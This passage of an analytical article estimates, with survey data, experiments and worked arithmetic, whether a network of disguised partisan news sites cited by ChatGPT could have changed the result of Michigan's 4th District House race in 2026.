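| Articles for the Republican only | Republican has a smaller lead, or none | Republican ahead by the same margin |
| Equal articles for both | Democrat ahead | Neither ahead |

NPR's questions about House races most resemble the case with articles for the Democrat only, where both explanations predict the same result. To distinguish the explanations, the researchers would have to test the other two cases. They would also have to vary the order of the articles, since models more often cite the source they read first, and include issues that each party likes to campaign on.

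This experiment could not show whether ChatGPT's sources lean left, because supplying the pages directly leaves out the search. Researchers could test that with a real race in which both sides had disguised sites, such as Alaska's Senate race. Novaknown reports that American Independent Media, a left-leaning publisher, was behind *The Alaska Independent*, while One Nation was behind the *Alaska Navigator*. Although the election is over, researchers can still have ChatGPT search for the candidates while the sites stay online.

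The researchers would ask neutral questions about that race and others like it, and record every page the search returned. They would compare left-leaning and right-leaning pages of similar age that matched the question equally well. The tilt would come from the search if it returned the left-leaning pages more often, and from the model if the search returned both equally often but ChatGPT cited the left-leaning ones more.

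Either version would have to be far larger than NPR's test. If ChatGPT cited pages for Democrats 50% of the time and matching pages for Republicans 40% of the time, researchers would need about 390 independent questions per party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each question five times, as Mochizuki and colleagues did, would give a steadier citation rate for that question, but it would not make up for having too few races.

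## Whether the sites could have changed votes

Associated Press' *Democrat Sean McCann wins election to U.S. House* (2026) reports that McCann beat the Republican incumbent, Bill Huizenga, in Michigan's 4th District. The agency called the race early in the afternoon of the day after the election. By then the Kalamazoo Beacon had been promoting McCann for about seven weeks, and ChatGPT had cited the site every time NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability.

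The Beacon could have changed a vote through ChatGPT only if a voter in the district used the chatbot, asked about the House race, got an answer that drew on the site, believed it, and then voted differently because of it. Only a fraction of voters gets past each step, and the fractions multiply. Surveys give a fair idea of how many people use chatbots for election information, and NPR's test gives a rough idea of how often ChatGPT cited the network. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from reading an answer to changing a vote.

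### Using AI and using it to choose a candidate

Many Americans use AI, but few use it to learn about elections. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026), published on 9 October, describes a survey of 1,568 likely voters commissioned by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. In that survey, 61% said they used AI tools a few times a month, and a quarter used them daily. Only 11% had used one for election information during this election cycle, and 4% in the past month. Such use probably rose as the election approached, but the survey was too early to measure that.

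Use for news is also limited. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, while 13% used them to get news. Pew's August 2025 survey, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, found that 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. The two surveys offered different answer choices, so the figures of 9% and 13% do not show how much use grew.

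Three more surveys from spring 2026 asked about politics specifically. They are Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), with 1,892 respondents; Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), with 1,000; and a poll with the Rainey Center, a policy organization, that the newsletter Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes. The results vary a great deal with the question:

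| Survey | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rainey Center poll in Anchor Change | Had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% |
| Consultants' foundation, in Greenwood | Had used AI for election information this cycle | 11% |
| Caucus AI | Planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| Verasight | Used chatbots at least sometimes to inform themselves about politics | About 44% |

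The gap between 9% and 44% is much too wide to be sampling error. Someone who once asked a chatbot to explain tariffs might count that as informing themselves about politics but not as learning about politics "as a voter". The lower figures are more useful for assessing the network, because its pages could turn up only when somebody asked about candidates. In Verasight's survey, 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for. Some of them may still have asked one for facts about a candidate, and the answer could have influenced them.

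Search summaries have a larger audience than chatbots. About four in ten voters in the consultants' survey had received election information from an AI summary in a search engine, and only 53% of those knew that AI had written it. If Google's summaries had cited the network for weeks, those citations could have mattered more than ChatGPT's. NPR found no such citations, although some voters may have seen the network in Google's ordinary results earlier in October.

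### Which questions lead to the network

Voters often turn to chatbots for the contests they know least about. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*, Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat, described asking Claude for help with a primary that had 61 candidates for governor. He narrowed the field to two Democrats, asked which was the better strategic choice, and filled out his ballot in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate and finished in an hour, compared with about 20 hours for the previous election.

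Voters face a simpler choice in a November House race than in those primaries because the ballot shows each candidate's party. Most voters who lean toward one party will vote for it without asking a chatbot. Those who do ask may want to know who is running or how to register. States United found that Wikipedia was the dominant source in AI answers to questions about candidates, so answers to broad questions would often have relied on sources other than the Beacon. NPR's rate of about half is therefore probably too high for the average voter's question.

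The surveys also cover every AI tool, while the best evidence about the network covers only ChatGPT. Gemini never cited the sites in NPR's test, and NPR did not test Claude, which Siebelink and Powers used. If ChatGPT handled 60% of the questions about the race and cited the network in half of its answers, and no other chatbot cited it, 30% of all the people asking would have seen a citation.

Some people who saw a citation were going to vote for McCann anyway. Caucus AI found that young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan to use chatbots for political information. Both groups lean Democratic, so an answer that favored the Democrat would often have reached people who already supported him. It could still have encouraged some of them to vote, or influenced their choices in less familiar races lower on the ballot.

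### Whether voters believe the answer

Only 1% of likely voters in the consultants' survey named AI tools as their most credible source of election information. In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of voters who used AI for political information said they trusted the answers, and trust was much lower among those who did not use it. If 9% of voters have used AI this way and 59% of them trust it, about 5% of all voters have used it and trust its answers.

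Even people who use chatbots differ in how much they trust the answers. Chris Johnson, a Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, asked ChatGPT to look at the primary candidates' voting histories and tell him who was the most libertarian. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer afterwards that he was not sure everything was correct. Powers checked some of Claude's links before voting. Checking links helps users catch invented claims, but it would have helped less with the Beacon, because the linked page had details about McCann's positions that seemed to confirm the answer.

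### What experiments have found

An experiment from the 2024 election resembles a voter asking AI about candidates. A team supported by Stanford Impact Labs, a program that funds social research, built an AI voter guide from Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that the candidates people chose matched their own policy preferences more closely if they used the guide than if they used whatever source they preferred. The guide's users also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party.

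This is evidence that AI answers can affect which candidate people choose. Stanford Impact Labs does not give the size of the effect or say whether it lasted. The guide drew on a balanced source, so it could move voters toward either party. An AI that used the Beacon as a main source could push all of them toward the same one.

Research on election rumors provides better evidence of how long an effect lasts. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. Some participants read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot that refuted false claims about noncitizen voting or errors in the voter rolls. Others received material on unrelated topics, such as making a plan to vote. All participants then read real published articles that made the false claims and rated their credibility.

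The refutations immediately reduced confidence in the rumors, and the effect remained when the researchers questioned 4,385 of the participants again between 11 and 15 November, one to three weeks after they first took part. A belief formed in mid-October could therefore have lasted until election day. The refutations also raised trust in the election at first, but that effect was smaller after the result was known, when supporters of the winner usually trust the election more and supporters of the loser trust it less.

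Neither experiment measured how citations to partisan sites affect votes. Someone can also accept a correction about dead people on the voter rolls without giving up anything important, whereas switching to the other party's candidate usually means going against years of habit.

### A persuasive conversation and a single link

In most research on AI persuasion, researchers design the conversation to change people's minds. The chatbot in the rumor experiment had a set of arguments to deliver, and participants could ask it to clarify them. In a conversation like this, a person can raise a particular doubt and the chatbot can respond to it. Linegar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such conversations produced sizable and lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories.

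ChatGPT had no instruction to promote McCann. It answered a question about several candidates, and the Beacon was probably one of a few sources. A user could read the answer in seconds and stop there. One such answer probably has a smaller effect than a conversation designed to persuade, so results from those conversations should not be used directly to estimate the network's effect.

The effect may not have been negligible, though. In the rumor experiment, a static article reduced belief in the rumors about as much as a chatbot that made the same points, which suggests that the conversation was not essential. Only about one participant in ten was assigned to the article, so the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that chatbots persuade because they produce factual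 claims and explain them clearly. A site full of detail about one candidate gives ChatGPT more claims to use.

Users may also be less guarded with an ordinary answer than with an argument, because they asked the question themselves and a ranking of candidates carries no warning that one side supplied much of the material. However, Rand said that AI tends to mirror its users' biases and to present candidates through the voter's own views. If so, many answers would reinforce a choice the voter had already made.

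The network's influence is only the difference it made. If ChatGPT would have praised McCann's plan even without the Beacon, then ChatGPT influenced the voters who were won over by that answer, but the network did not.

### A worked estimate

These steps can be combined into a rough estimate for a House district:

votes changed = voters × share who ask a chatbot about the race × share of those who see a network citation × share of those who change their vote because of it

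Suppose that 350,000 people vote, 10% of them ask a chatbot about the race, half of those see a citation to the network, and 2% of that group change their vote. These assumed numbers give 350,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 350 changed votes, or one in a thousand.

The turnout assumption of 350,000 voters is the safest. The Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026) puts the number of voters at more than 4.8 million, an average of about 370,000 in each of the state's 13 districts. Using that average would raise the estimate by only about 20 votes.

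The other inputs are much less certain. In each of the first three rows below, one input changes and the others stay at their middle values:

| Input | Low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask a chatbot about the race | 2%: 70 votes | 10%: 350 votes | 15%: 525 votes |
| Those who see a network citation | 10%: 70 votes | 50%: 350 votes | 75%: 525 votes |
| Those who change their vote because of it | 0.2%: 35 votes | 2%: 350 votes | 5%: 875 votes |
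| All three together | About 1 vote | 350 votes | About 1,970 votes |

The middle value for asking a chatbot is generous because it is nearly as high as the 11% of likely voters who had used AI for any election information during the cycle, many of whom would have asked about other races or how to vote. The middle value for citations is also generous because it treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. If 5% of voters asked about the race and 30% of those who asked saw a citation, the estimate would fall to 105 votes.

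No survey or experiment discussed here supports a particular value for the share who change their vote. Two percent is a guess, and so are 0.2% and 5%. The estimate is proportional to this share, so using 4% instead of 2% would double it.

### The margin in Michigan's 4th District

An early count on the morning after the election had McCann ahead by around 6,500 votes, according to *State Senator Sean McCann knocks off incumbent Republican Congressman Bill Huizenga* (Arney, 2026), which took the figure from the Lansing news service MIRS. The state certified its results on 23 November, and candidates then had two days to request a recount. *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout* (Jackson, 2026) reported that nobody had filed a request by that afternoon.

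A voter who switches from Huizenga to McCann moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. About 3,250 such switches would have accounted for McCann's entire lead. A McCann vote from someone who would otherwise have stayed home or backed a minor candidate moves the margin by only one, so it would have taken 6,500 of those.

The middle estimate of 350 switched votes would have changed the margin by 700, about a ninth of McCann's lead. Even with all three inputs at their high values, McCann would have won by more than 2,500 votes without the network. About 19% of the 17,500 people estimated to have seen a citation in the middle case would have had to switch for the network to decide the race. With the high values for how many people asked and how many saw a citation, about 8% would have had to switch. Few political messages persuade that large a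 share of people, and each citation was one source in a written answer.

Early reports differed on the size of McCann's lead. Another outlet reported 50.1% to 43.3%, which would be a gap of nearly 24,000 votes among 350,000 voters. If that is closer to the certified count, the network is even less likely to have decided the race.

Bot Mutiny names only one of the other nine House candidates with dedicated sites, JoAnna Mendoza of Arizona. The same arithmetic applies to all nine races if their electorates are of similar size. With the middle inputs, the network could have changed the winner only where the promoted Democrat won by fewer than 700 votes. With the high inputs, the limit would be a little over 3,900. Where the Democrat lost, the network did not change who won, though it may have narrowed the margin.

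A small number of votes could matter most in city council races. Suppose 10,000 people vote in one and 10% of them ask a chatbot about it. Suppose also that all 1,000 see a citation to one of the sites, since ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report for every council candidate NPR asked about. If 2% of those people change their vote, that is 20 votes. If 10% do, because they know almost nothing else about the candidates and the ballot shows no party, it is 100. Candidates sometimes win council seats by margins of that size.

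The assumption that 10% of voters ask a chatbot about the race is much harder to defend for a council seat than for Congress, because many people vote in council races without looking up any of the candidates. But someone who photographs a ballot and asks about everything on it, as Powers did, would ask about the council race even without any special interest in it. Bot Mutiny does not name the five candidates or their cities, so these estimates can't be compared with the margins in those races.

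### Why the result cannot settle it

The operator wanted McCann to win, but the statewide shift toward Democrats is a much larger explanation for the victory than the network. Democrats won nine of Michigan's 13 House seats, three more than in 2024, and their share of the statewide House vote rose by about 5.4 percentage points. In a district with 350,000 voters, a rise of that size equals about 19,000 votes, more than 50 times the middle estimate for the network.

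The vote totals cannot be used to separate the effect of the Beacon from the effects of McCann's message, a late endorsement or the national mood. McCann won Kalamazoo County by 74,299 votes to 39,793. The Associated Press reports that he presented himself as a bipartisan problem-solver. Arney reports that Phil Tanis, a former mayor of Holland who had run against Huizenga in the Republican primary, endorsed McCann near the end of the campaign.

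Comparing all ten House districts with similar ones that the network ignored would not help much either. The operator chose competitive races, in which a Democrat already had a reasonable chance, so the promoted candidates might well have done better than others without any help. The effect is also too small to detect. Under the middle estimate, the sites would raise a candidate's share of the vote by 0.1 percentage points. If results in comparable districts typically differ by three points for other reasons, researchers would need about 7,000 districts with sites like these, far more than the 435 in the House, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

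### Data that would narrow the estimate

OpenAI has the records that would help most. It could count how many conversations between 15 September and 3 November asked about each of the ten House races, how many of the answers cited the network, and how many of those ranked the promoted candidate first. It could publish totals for each race without revealing what any user asked. ChatGPT sometimes adds a user's approximate location to its searches, so OpenAI might also be able to estimate how many users were in or near each district.

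That count could rule out a decisive effect without any evidence about persuasion. If McCann led by 6,500 votes and fewer than 3,250 voters in Michigan's 4th District saw a citation to the network, switched votes could not have decided the race even if all of those voters had changed sides. If the number of voters who saw one was closer to the 17,500 in the middle case, the answer would depend on how persuasive the citations were.

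If the sites' operator or its hosting company kept access logs, they would show how often ChatGPT opened a page at a user's request and how many people clicked through to read it. They would not show how many people read ChatGPT's answer without clicking, or how often ChatGPT relied on a copy of the page from its search index. A low number of visits would therefore not prove that few voters had seen the material.

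Neither kind of record would show whether anyone changed their mind. To test that, researchers could show one group of voters real ChatGPT answers about a race written with the network's pages among the sources, show another group answers written without them, and ask both groups whom they would vote for. Surveying the same people again a week or two later would show whether any effect lasted. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the promoted candidate's support from 50% to 52%, the researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group, or fewer if they also asked about voting intentions beforehand. Detecting a rise of 0.2 points would take nearly a million people in each group, so an experiment of realistic size could rule out a large effect but not a very small one.
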